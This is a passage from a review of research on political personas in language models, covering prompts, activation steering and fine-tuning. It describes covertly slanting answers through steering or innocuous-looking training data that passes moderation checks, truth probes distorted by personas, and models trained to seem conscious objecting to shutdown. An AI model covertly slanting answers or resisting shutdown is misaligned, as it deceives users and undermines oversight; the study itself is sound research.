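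These errors can mislead the public about what a party stands for. In April 2025, the companion platform Character.ai hosted 22 chatbots of Weidel with a combined 341,486 chats. Batzner and colleagues tested the most popular one and found that it agreed with the AfD's official positions only 58% of the time.

### Votes in the European Parliament

Members of parliament provide a more detailed target because each has a personal voting record. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* covers 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. Four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models received a member's personal details and party, along with the speeches from the debate with all names removed, and had to vote for, vote against or abstain.

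Llama 3.1 70B did best, with a weighted F1 score of 0.793. F1 combines how often the model is right when it predicts a type of vote with how many of the real votes of that type it correctly predicts, and the weighted version counts common types for more. Real members voted in favour about 77% of the time, so always predicting "for" would score 0.666, and the persona's contribution is the improvement over that score. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 70B voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, so its default answers were already close to how most members voted.

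There is good evidence that Llama 3.1 70B used the personas as well as the speeches. When the researchers replaced the speeches with ones arguing the opposite side, its score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753 (both without written reasoning). The member's national party was the most useful detail in the persona.

The model predicted centre-left and liberal members best and members of the far left and far right worst. As with the AfD leader, the match was weakest for politicians far from the model's default position, where a persona has to shift the model's answers the most. The model also hardly ever abstained.

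### Real people and the problem of caricature

A party takes one position on each issue, but its voters disagree with each other and often with the party. A persona that matches the voters' average view can therefore still miss how much their views vary.

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues tested demographic personas, which brought models' opinions closer to those of the groups described. But according to Bućan and colleagues' summary of the work, the personas were surprisingly ineffective at correcting the models' bias towards the opinions of liberal, wealthy and well-educated Americans. Those models are now several generations old. Newer ones follow personas much more readily, and the main concern now is whether they exaggerate the views of the personas they are given.

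*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) looked for exaggeration in models' moral judgements. The researchers used a questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They had four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answer on a six-point scale, and compared the answers with those of 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives from a 2009 study.

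When the prompt asked only for a liberal's perspective, the answers were close to those of real liberals on fairness and purity and moderately different on the rest. When it asked for a conservative's perspective, they differed from those of real conservatives on all five foundations. Biographies made the conservative match worse. Personas such as a 61-year-old hardware store owner in Iowa scored about 1.4 points above real conservatives on both authority and purity, a difference of 2.64 standard deviations for authority and 2.30 for purity. The gap on loyalty was 1.1 points but only 0.89 standard deviations, because those answers varied more. The large standardized differences on authority and purity therefore reflect low variation in the answers as well as higher averages.

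Some of the exaggeration may come from a general tendency to agree with statements, whatever their politics. Even without a persona, the models agreed more than people did with statements from all five foundations. Agreeing with everything raises the scores for authority and purity, which makes a respondent look conservative. The models' default answers resembled their "conservative" ones on every foundation except fairness. The human comparison group is also an imperfect match for the personas, because its answers are from 2009 and it was mostly American, while some of the liberal personas live in Singapore and Vancouver.

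*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) examines which persona details cause the exaggeration. It compares GPT-4o mini's partisan personas with the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, on how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other one. With full personas, the gap was wider than in the survey. Removing only the persona's feelings about the parties brought it down to the survey's level, and removing more details made it too narrow.

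Deleting only the respondent's feelings about the parties from the description fixes the average, but this is not evidence that the persona has become accurate. Those feelings were real information about the respondent, so the model should have done better with them than without them. It seems more likely that the model exaggerates whatever partisan details it gets, and that leaving one out happens to cancel the error.

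### Too consistent to be a voter

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) is the most detailed comparison with survey data so far. The researchers gave recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents and had the models answer the same questions. One of the surveys asked 622 people about climate policy, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The table shows the results for that survey as multiples of the human figure, so 1 would be a perfect match.

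| Measure | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Variety of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Variation that party accounts for | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

These errors are large, since two separate samples of real people differ by no more than about 10% on the first three measures and 20% on the last. If party accounted for 10% of the variation in real respondents' answers, it would account for about 76% of the variation in the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol's simulated respondents.

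Real voters are less ideologically consistent than the simulated ones. Bang and colleagues draw on Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged have consistent ideologies. By that standard, the simulated voters resemble activists. The two open models made the same errors on two other surveys, including the long-running national General Social Survey.

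GPT-6.1 Sol was the strongest of the three models and the least realistic, but the comparison is not quite fair. It answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, so it could use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent, while the researchers read the other two models' answers to each question separately. Still, all three models exaggerated in the same direction, and the two open models did so without access to their earlier answers.

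According to Bućan and colleagues, *Large Language Models are often politically extreme* (Aldahoul and colleagues, 2025) found that a moderate average could conceal extreme positions on particular topics, and that models' positions varied less than voters' but more than legislators'. Whether a model is too uniform or too inconsistent therefore depends on whom it is supposed to represent. A persona for a member of Congress should keep closer to the party line than one for a voter.

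### Variety and noise

Researchers can make uniform answers more random by raising the temperature, adding a life story, or telling the model that real people often hold mixed views. These methods reduce the correlations between issues, but mainly by making each simulated person less consistent.

A standard formula from psychology shows why this can look like an improvement. If two questions are equally reliable,

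observed correlation = true correlation × reliability

Reliability here is the correlation between a person's answers to the same question on two occasions. Suppose a model's answers on taxes and climate policy correlate at 0.6, while human answers correlate at 0.3. Adding enough noise to the model's answers to reduce their reliability from 1 to 0.5 lowers the observed correlation to 0.3. The simulated public then matches the survey on this measure, although half of the variation in its answers is random.

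Bang and colleagues could detect this because many of the respondents in their main survey answered the same questions again ten days later. With the usual remedies, Qwen's simulated people were only 33% to 59% as reliable as the real ones. When the team forced the answers to be consistent, the improvement in the correlations disappeared.

They instead build lasting differences into the personas. Each simulated person gets a level of political engagement, a set of personal values and, on some issues, a departure from their party's usual view. For example, the prompt might say that the person is somewhat more liberal on taxes than most people who share their politics. Less engaged people depart from their party on more issues. The researchers assign these traits at random and then adjust the answers to match the survey's averages within each party.

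In Qwen, this brought reliability to 95% of the human level. The error in the correlations was 1.68, compared with 2.24 to 2.54 for other personas that the researchers had made similarly consistent, and 1.10 between two samples of real people. GPT-6.1 Sol improved only partially. Because the adjustment needs real survey results, the match with each party's averages is built in, and researchers cannot use the method for questions that real people have never been asked.

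Random departures from an ideology can produce a realistic amount of disagreement but assign it to the wrong personas. A Catholic trade unionist who opposes abortion, for example, holds an unusual combination of views for reasons that a model would have to infer from the person's life. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues wrote some personas with mixed traits, such as a Catholic seamstress in rural New Mexico whom they classed as liberal, but pooled their answers with those of more typical liberals. Comparing such personas separately with real respondents who share their traits would show whether a model can represent people who do not fit their party's stereotype.

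## Steering through activations and fine-tuning instead of prompts

A persona changes the text that a model reads, but researchers can also change how the model processes that text. In activation steering, they add numbers to the model's internal state while it writes an answer. In fine-tuning, they train the model further, which changes its weights. Neither method requires the prompt to mention politics.

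### Finding a political direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the later layers use to work out what comes next. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. If conservative texts tend to produce points in one region and liberal texts in another, the line from one region to the other is a political direction. Researchers find and use such a direction in five steps:

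1. Collect two sets of texts with opposing politics, or prompts about people whose politics are known.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations.
3. Calculate the direction.
4. Test it on texts or people left out of step 3.
5. Add the direction to the activations while the model writes a new answer.

The simplest calculation in step 3 is a difference of means. If the conservative texts have an average activation of m_C and the liberal texts m_L, then

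v = (m_C - m_L) / ‖m_C - m_L‖

The denominator is the length of the difference, so v always has a length of 1. A direction can also come from the weights of a probe, a simple model that predicts a political position from the activations. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a third method, which finds the direction along which the differences between matched left-wing and right-wing statements vary most. It learns a separate direction for each dimension of politics, while most work in this area uses a single liberal-conservative direction.

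In step 5, the software replaces an activation x with

x′ = x + α × σ × v

Here σ is the standard deviation of the activations along the direction, and α sets the strength. A negative α steers the other way. Suppose activations have only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for conservative texts and (1, 1) for liberal texts. The direction is then (1, 0). If σ is 0.5 and α is 4, a neutral text at (2, 1) moves to (4, 1), beyond the conservative average. The later layers process the altered numbers as if the text had produced them.

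### A direction learned from members of Congress

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a liberal-conservative direction in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians: the members of the 2019-2021 Congress and the president. They fitted probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on voting records and runs from -1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).

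They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it needed 1,024 probes. On politicians left out of the fitting, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation with the real scores of 0.854 in Llama, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Probes that could also fit curved relationships did about equally well, which supports the idea that the models represent this axis as a straight line. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15.

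In a two-party system, a large part of such a correlation can come from party alone. Suppose that half the politicians belong to each party and that every Democrat has a more liberal score than every Republican. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. Llama's figure would then break down as

0.854 = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.42

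where 0.42 is the rank correlation within each party. On these assumptions, the probe can tell moderates from committed partisans to some extent, but it is much better at telling Democrats from Republicans.

The models might also have memorised the politicians' voting scores, since the prompts contained little besides a name. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without refitting them, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant. This is good evidence of a more general political direction, because the voting scores contain no ratings of news outlets.

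To test whether the direction affects what the models write, the researchers added it to the most predictive heads and asked for statements on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the 1,134 resulting texts on a seven-point political scale, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of ten human raters from across the political spectrum. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 in Llama, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Steering strength therefore accounted for about 37% of the variation in slant in Llama but only about 15% in the other two. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. Beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, the texts became incoherent or incomplete.

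Steering the early and middle layers changed the texts, but steering the middle to last layers had almost no effect, even though Vicuna's most predictive head was in layer 24 of 32. A head can therefore contain a lot of political information but have little influence on the answer, so an accurate probe is not enough to show that steering will work.

### Steering answers to the PCT

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used the PCT to measure the effect of steering. They first measured baselines for seven open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse families, using 14 languages and 11 versions of the instruction for each statement. Within each family, the larger models scored further towards the libertarian left.

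Gurgurov and colleagues then steered one of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts to find the 256 attention heads, a quarter of the total, that best separated the two. The best probe classified 90% of texts correctly. For each chosen head, they calculated the difference between its mean activations on the two sets of texts and added it at a strength of 25. In English, the model's PCT position moved in the intended direction under all 11 versions of the instruction. They plot the positions without listing coordinates, so the result is stronger evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

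The English directions also moved the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but they often left some statements without a usable answer. The table shows the average number of such statements out of the 62 in the PCT.

| Language | No steering | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
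| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

In Turkish, steering towards liberal positions left more than half of the questionnaire unanswered. The measured position could change simply because it is based on a different set of statements, so the shifts in Turkish, Romanian and French are much less certain than those in English and Slovenian.

The strength of the intervention is a likely cause of the failures. Since v has a length of 1, a strength of 25 moves each chosen head's activation by 25 standard deviations along the political direction, much further than ordinary text would. (Kim and colleagues' steering strengths are on a different scale because they did not standardise the length of their directions.) A lower strength might leave more answers usable, but even at 20, an average of 19.8 Turkish statements had no usable answer.

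One political direction can also combine many narrower patterns. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) breaks down a partisan direction that separates the tweets of Democrats and Republicans in Congress. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and the autoencoder represents it with 64 of 32,768 possible features. A feature can point along the partisan direction without helping much to tell the parties apart. Steering could therefore have side effects, in part because adding the whole direction could strengthen features that have little to do with party.

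### How a persona rearranges associations

Steering with a fixed direction assumes that the direction means the same thing in every context. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested this by giving eight open models the system prompt "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". For each persona, they recorded the activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes from pairs of opposites, such as good-bad, soft-hard and liberal-conservative.

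In Llama 3.1 8B without a system prompt, a word's position on the liberal-conservative axis had almost no correlation with its position on the good-bad axis (0.02). With the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), and with the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79). Other associations changed less. The liberal persona linked "collective" with "strong" and "successful", and the conservative persona linked "hard" with "good".

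The changes were similar across the eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs. They also resembled real differences in partisan language. Kozlowski and colleagues trained simple word models separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with about 69 million tokens on each side. The differences between these word models had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the personas.

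The researchers then measured what they call spillovers, the effects that steering along one axis has on another. For example, they pushed the activations towards "soft" while the model decided whether it associated a word more with "good" or "bad". They scaled each push to a third of the activation's length and tested 1,056 combinations of axes on 1,000 words.

| Source of the associations used for prediction | Correlation with spillovers, liberal persona | Correlation with spillovers, conservative persona |
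|---|---|---|
| Same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Each persona's own associations predicted the spillovers best. A researcher who calculates a direction without a persona and then adds it to a model with one may therefore get different side effects than in testing. But even the opposite persona's associations predicted the spillovers fairly well, which means that much of the model's structure stays the same across personas.

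The same problem affects tools that monitor a model's internal state. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes on a model with no persona to separate true statements from false ones on uncontroversial subjects, where the probes were 94% to 99% accurate. When they applied the same probes to disputed political claims under the conservative persona, all three types of probe rated the typical claim favoured by liberals as more likely false than true. The ratings from probes for moral acceptability changed even more. These probes gave the typical conservative position a 3% to 21% chance of being acceptable with the liberal persona and a 67% to 97% chance with the conservative one.

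The evidence does not establish whether a persona changes what the model believes. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the answer, where the model may already be preparing to say what a conservative would say. When they averaged the activations over the user's whole message instead, the differences between the personas were about half as large. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) raise the same question in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* about a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882, which denies all knowledge of DNA. A probe that classified the denial as true could be detecting a change in the model's own representation of the facts, or only what the character would endorse.

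### Training on economics or music

Fine-tuning can change a model's politics even if the training examples never mention a party or politician. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* shows this with GPT-4.1, mostly using sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. One set contained 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose, such as an argument for taxing consumption instead of capital. Other versions gave left-leaning or balanced answers to the same questions, or used a more conversational style. Two further sets contained 100 questions about music, with answers favoring country in the right-coded set and pop, indie and hip-hop in the left-coded one. Claude Opus 4 wrote the answers, and every set passed OpenAI's moderation check for training data.

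The researchers trained one model on each set, then tested each model on the PCT and the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat with the answer options in both orders.

| Training data | PCT economic, social | Closest German party |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | -8.38, -8.10 | Greens, 86.1% |
| Right-leaning economics, academic | -4.00, -6.62 | Greens, 74.6% |
| Right-leaning economics, conversational | +1.38, -5.95 | FDP, 76.6% |
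| Balanced economics, academic | -3.50, -5.74 | Greens, 77.8% |
| Left-leaning economics, academic | -10.00, -9.49 | Left, 92.7% |
| Right-coded music | +3.38, +6.10 | AfD, 88.8% |
| Left-coded music | -9.63, -8.82 | Left, 92.1% |

The shift carried over to German politics, although the training answers concerned general economics or music. The model trained on right-coded music answers moved 18.4 points across the PCT chart and scored 88.8% of the available Wahl-O-Mat points for agreement with the right-wing AfD. In Batzner and colleagues' study, the much older ChatGPT-3.5 reached only 55.9% with a persona of the AfD's leader, on a different set of statements.

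As with left-wing personas, the left-leaning sets had little room to move a model that already started near the left-libertarian corner.

The balanced economics model ended slightly further right on the PCT than the model trained on right-leaning answers in the same style, so part of the shift must come from something the two training sets share, such as the technical language of economics or the habit of weighing costs. But the right-leaning content did matter on a broader test, in which a GPT-4.1 judge scored answers on ten other subjects, from criminal justice to education, between 0 (right) and 1 (left). The right-leaning model moved 0.20 to the right on average and the balanced one 0.05. Scores from judges in three other model families showed much the same pattern.

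The style of the training answers had inconsistent effects. Conversational answers about right-leaning economics caused a smaller shift than academic ones on the ten subjects (0.13 versus 0.20), but a much larger shift on the PCT. Because there was only one trained model for each set, some of these differences could be due to chance.

Training on the music answers produced the largest shift to the right. The paper suggests that the model infers what kind of person would give the training answers and then applies that identity to other subjects. A preference for country music and a demand for lyrics "that aren't filthy" fit a recognisable kind of American conservative. The music answers are also short, confident opinions, so they may have taught the model to take sides more readily than the economics answers did.

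Some of the effect may be a loss of restraint. On a scale of extreme content from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.09 on prompts probing hard-right views and 0.11 on prompts probing hard-left ones. The right-leaning economics model scored higher on both, at 0.28 and 0.31. A purely right-wing identity would not explain the increase on hard-left prompts.

### Spread from ordinary training data

A company could cause such a shift by accident. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 62 business and finance questions, on topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts. The right-leaning and left-leaning versions of this set still shifted answers on other subjects about three quarters as much as the main economics sets did. Training on fifty answers about workplace policy that emphasised diversity and structural causes moved the model left 90% as far as the left-leaning economics set did.

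The political models scored within one percentage point of the original model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so general ability tests like this one would not have revealed the change. Mixing an equal number of non-political examples into the training data almost removed the average shift caused by right-leaning economics examples but left about half of the shift caused by left-leaning ones.

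According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data*, Kai Chen and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that the effects of training on openly political examples spread from one topic to others. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) traces this spread to "general political neurons", individual units that affect the model's stance on many topics. Training on immigration can therefore change answers about taxes if it changes units that influence both. This explanation fits spread between political topics well, but it is less clear how training on answers about country music would affect the same units.

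### Examples in the prompt compared with training

*Innocuous-Seeming Data* also tested whether a prompt could produce the same shifts. The researchers put five training examples in the original model's system prompt and told the model that these showed how it should respond. On new economics questions, the right-leaning examples moved the answers by 0.21, almost as much as training did (0.26).

On the ten other subjects, left-leaning examples in the prompt moved the model by about 0.15, compared with about 0.21 for training. Right-leaning examples had almost no effect, while training moved the model by 0.20. These results support the claim that training spreads much further than prompting well for right-leaning economics, but only weakly for left-leaning economics. The comparison also favored training, since the trained models were given 200 examples four times each and the prompted ones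 were given five.

A prompt can also have a larger effect than training. In a separate check, the researchers compared ways of making GPT-4.1 respond as if it were conscious. Training produced the associated attitudes, such as objecting to being shut down, 31.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% for ten examples in the prompt and 82.3% for an instruction to pretend to be conscious.

A model's self-description is a poor guide to how fully it has taken on a role, just as it is to its default politics. *Personascope*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes models that all introduced themselves as Lord Voldemort in nearly identical words. But when asked a question that tested the character's values, some refused on safety grounds and others gave ruthless advice.

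### Choosing between the three routes

| | Prompt | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Any chat service | Control of the software running the model, usually with open weights | Open weights or a company's training service |
| How long it lasts | Until someone removes it, but it can fade | While the software adds the direction | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
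| Known side effects | Changes on issues the persona did not mention | Unusable answers and altered associations | Shifts on unrelated subjects, more extreme answers |
| Visible to the user | Only if the user wrote it or the company publishes it | No | No, unless the company discloses it |

Prompts suit most research on political personas because they work on commercial models and researchers can change them in seconds. But their effect may fade during a long conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested seven models in long conversations and found that they followed their personas less closely over time, returning towards their default behaviour. A questionnaire given at the start of a conversation would not detect this change.

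Activation steering allows finer control of strength than prompting, since α can take any value, and it leaves the prompt free for the user's question. It is most useful for studying how an open model represents politics. Anyone using it should report how many answers are unusable at each strength.

Fine-tuning makes sense when a developer wants a lasting change and can test the result on many subjects, not only the intended one. Before fine-tuning, the developer can easily check for unwanted shifts by putting a few training examples in a prompt, but this check can miss a large shift, as it did with the right-leaning economics examples.

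Kim et al. and Gurgurov et al. warn that companies or others could use activation steering to slant answers without telling users. An auditor can find the effect of fine-tuning by testing the trained model. That test can miss activation steering, because the software that runs the model adds the steering direction without changing the weights. As with a hidden system prompt, the auditor has to test the product itself.

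## Checking whether the result holds in other models, questionnaires and tasks

If a persona moves one model's score on one questionnaire, the cause may be the model, the persona's wording or the questions. Researchers can find out which by changing one of them at a time. Running the same prompts on other models is easiest, and trying a different set of personas is the next easiest. Using a second questionnaire takes more work because its scores are hard to compare with those from the first, and researchers have to write and test new questions. Tests with essays, moderation decisions and long conversations are the most demanding, but they are closest to how people use the models.

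### The same personas in other models

Bućan and colleagues compared how their personas changed individual answers in seven commercial models. For each 8values statement q, they calculated

shift(q) = average answer with the persona - average answer without it

on the scale from -2 to +2. Each model then had a list of 70 shifts for each persona. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is high when the shifts put the statements in a similar order.

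With the most extreme personas, the average correlation between models was 0.81 for the economic right, 0.79 for the authoritarian, 0.73 for the economic left and 0.66 for the libertarian. With the moderate personas, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.46. Under the extreme authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three quarters of the statements.

Bućan and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether such correlations could arise by chance. They shuffled each model's shifts among the statements and recalculated the average correlation, 2,000 times for each persona. In 95% of the shuffles the average was below about 0.05, so chance does not explain the actual correlations. But this test is easy to pass, because a shuffle can swap the shift for a statement about surveillance with the shift for one about trade. Any two models that interpret the word "authoritarian"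 correctly would change their answers about surveillance more than their answers about trade, which is enough to make their shifts correlate more than shuffled ones. Shuffling only among statements on the same axis would be a harder test, which the researchers leave to future work.

They interpret the lower correlations under moderate personas as a sign that each model then behaves in its own way. Random variation could also lower the correlations, because it makes up a larger share of each shift when a milder persona causes a smaller shift. Splitting each model's ten runs in half and correlating the halves would show how much of the drop comes from random variation.

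Even a very high correlation would be weak evidence that the personas are realistic. All seven models could have learned from the same web pages which answers the quiz counts as authoritarian. They would then shift on the same statements even if few real authoritarians answer that way. The same could happen if one developer had trained its model on another's outputs. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these explanations from a shared ability to follow instructions, because they see only the models' answers. Agreement between models does show that the effect is not specific to one model.

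### A different source of personas

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* repeated its experiment with 20,000 Nemotron descriptions, each combining a general profile with a professional one. The researchers compared these with 20,000 random PersonaHub descriptions, using the same models, prompt and questionnaire. Equal sample sizes matter because a larger sample usually covers more of the chart.

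The replication reproduced both the left-libertarian cluster and the wider spread of personas in the larger models, although the density and spread of the positions differed somewhat between the collections. The researchers repeated only the test without political labels, so their finding that "left leaning libertarian" moved three small models to the right economically and their findings about business and history personas still come only from PersonaHub personas.

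The GPT-5.1 pilot did include the labels, and the right-authoritarian label moved the model visibly further. The pilot's 100 characters are too few to measure coverage but may be enough to measure an average shift. In the large open models, the standard deviation of the shift across characters was at most 1.9 points. If GPT-5.1 is similar, the average over 100 characters would be accurate to within about 0.4 points. The pilot's main weakness is that it covers only one commercial model.

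### A second questionnaire

A persona that makes a model more right-wing on one economic questionnaire should do so on another. Bućan and colleagues used only 8values and Bernardelle and colleagues only the PCT, and both teams list testing other questionnaires as future work. When fine-tuning shifted models' results on the PCT, the shifts carried over to the Wahl-O-Mat, but shifts caused by a persona in a prompt may not.

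Researchers who compare results across questionnaires need to match the axes first, especially the social ones. If a persona moves a model on the PCT's social axis but not on the government axis of 8values, it may have changed the model's answers about morals but not those about the state. The scales also have different lengths and starting points, so the share of the available distance that the model moves is a better measure to compare than the number of points.

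*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) describes a test that moves further from political questions. It gives seven models a left-wing or right-wing persona and measures how their scores shift on ten basic values, such as tradition and security. It then compares these shifts with value differences in the European Social Survey, which included 11,152 left-wing and 11,537 right-wing respondents. If H is the list of ten human differences and L the list of ten model shifts, their cosine similarity is

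cos(H, L) = (H · L) / (‖H‖ × ‖L‖)

A score of +1 means the persona shifts values in the same pattern as in people, and -1 means the opposite pattern. A questionnaire about values is a useful check because a model cannot do well on it just by recalling a party's policies.

Cosine similarity ignores the size of the differences, however. Suppose right-wing people score 0.2 points higher than average on tradition and 0.1 lower on openness to change, while the persona shifts the model's scores by 1.0 and -0.5. The cosine similarity is +1, although the model exaggerates both differences fivefold. Political personas often exaggerate, so researchers should also report the ratio of the two vectors' lengths, ‖L‖/‖H‖, which is 5 in this example.

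### Questions the model may have seen before

Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have seen the PCT's statements during training. A business persona's market-friendly answers might therefore reflect only what the model learned about the PCT, rather than a general association between business and market-friendly views.

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) developed five tests for this problem and ran them on 21 models and four psychological questionnaires, which cover personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism. They did not include the PCT. In the last two rows of the table, a lower score means the model did better.

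| Test | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write out a question, given its number (similarity to the original) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.32 for a general description of the trait |
| Fill in a missing key word | 39% | 79% | 35% | About 25% for the weakest models |
| Name the trait that a question measures (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
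| State how many points each answer earns (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Choose answers that produce a requested score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Of the five tests that Han and colleagues use to measure contamination, the first two are much better evidence of memorisation because they depend on the exact words. A model can pass the other three by understanding the question. Someone who had never seen the personality test could still guess that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" measures extraversion, and choose an answer to raise or lower the score. On the first test, the average model did no better than a general description of the trait, but GPT-5 clearly did better.

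Researchers could adapt the word test to the PCT, for example by deleting "predator" from its statement about "predator multinationals" and asking the model for the missing word. They could then write new statements on the same issues and compare the persona's effect on the old and new ones. For instance, "the freer the market, the freer the people" could become "People have more control over their lives when the government leaves businesses alone." If the effect disappears, it probably depended on the familiar wording. If it only shrinks, the new statements may be less clear, which they could check by giving both sets to people whose politics they know. Half of the new statements should express the opposite view, because inverting the questions reversed the apparent effect in most of the models Bianchi and colleagues tested.

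Two results together suggest that models do not always exploit a questionnaire's scoring. When Han and colleagues asked Qwen 3 14B and 32B for a particular score on the psychological questionnaires, the models missed it by only 0.15 and 0.23 points on average. Debevc and colleagues gave the same two models an authoritarian-left persona on the PCT, and only 44% and 46% of their social answers pointed towards authority. A model aiming for the PCT's authoritarian-left corner should have given more such answers. This evidence is indirect because the questionnaires differ and Debevc and colleagues did not ask for a score.

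### Hate speech and sentiment

Outside questionnaires, a persona could affect how a model classifies other people's words. Debevc and colleagues gave their eight Gemma and Qwen models 13,320 texts about ten groups, including women, Muslims and white people. Half the texts about each group were hateful. The models classified each text as hate speech against the group or not, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to "hate".

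The average probability varied across political personas with a standard deviation of at most 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. Debevc and colleagues consider this modest compared with the effects of the target group and model size. They measured how well models detect hateful texts with AUC, the chance that a model rates a random hateful text above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. Without a persona, the average AUC ranged from 0.57 for texts about women to 0.69 for texts about LGBTQ+ people. The average AUC over the ten groups was 0.52 for the smallest Gemma model and just under 0.7 for the largest.

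These figures are not directly comparable, because a persona can change a model's decisions without changing its AUC. Suppose a persona raises the model's estimate of the probability that a text is harmful by 0.13 for every text. The order of the texts stays the same, so the AUC does too. But a harmless text would go from 0.40 to 0.53, and a platform that removes everything above 0.50 would delete it. The largest persona effects are therefore big enough to matter in moderation.

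The same models also judged whether 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative attitude towards a target. They did best without a persona. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points with centrist personas, and by between 9.3 and 11.7 points with the authoritarian, left-wing, right-wing and libertarian ones. On 30 topics, the largest drop is only three or four extra mistakes. The models probably sometimes gave the persona's opinion instead of identifying the attitude in the text. Left-wing and right-wing personas lowered accuracy by about the same amount, so a persona's position on the compass was a poor predictor of its effect on accuracy.

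### Content moderation with extreme personas

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) studied moderation by models given biographies instead of ideological labels. Six open models, three of which could process images, first took the PCT as each of the 200,000 PersonaHub characters. For each model, the researchers selected 100 characters from each corner of the chart, and a separate set of 200 from the far left and 200 from the far right of the economic axis. The models then moderated 10,000 texts from the dataset that Debevc and colleagues used, as well as 458 memes and 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups.

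Personas hardly changed accuracy on the 10,000 texts. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% on average with one. The clearest change was on the memes, where the 7B image model's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.3%. With a persona, it labelled only 3% to 6% of the memes hateful, although about half of them were.

Personas had a slightly larger effect on how many texts the models flagged. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7% of the texts with libertarian-left personas and 31.5% with authoritarian-right ones. With the libertarian-left personas, it flagged more of the hateful texts but also more of the harmless ones, so its accuracy barely changed.

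The largest differences came from the Reddit posts. All of these were hateful, so the table shows the percentage that each model correctly flagged.

| Model | Attacks on liberals: left persona, right persona | Attacks on conservatives: left persona, right persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.4%, 47.9% | 56.2%, 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54.0%, 37.3% | 43.4%, 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6%, 51.0% | 53.9%, 61.6% |

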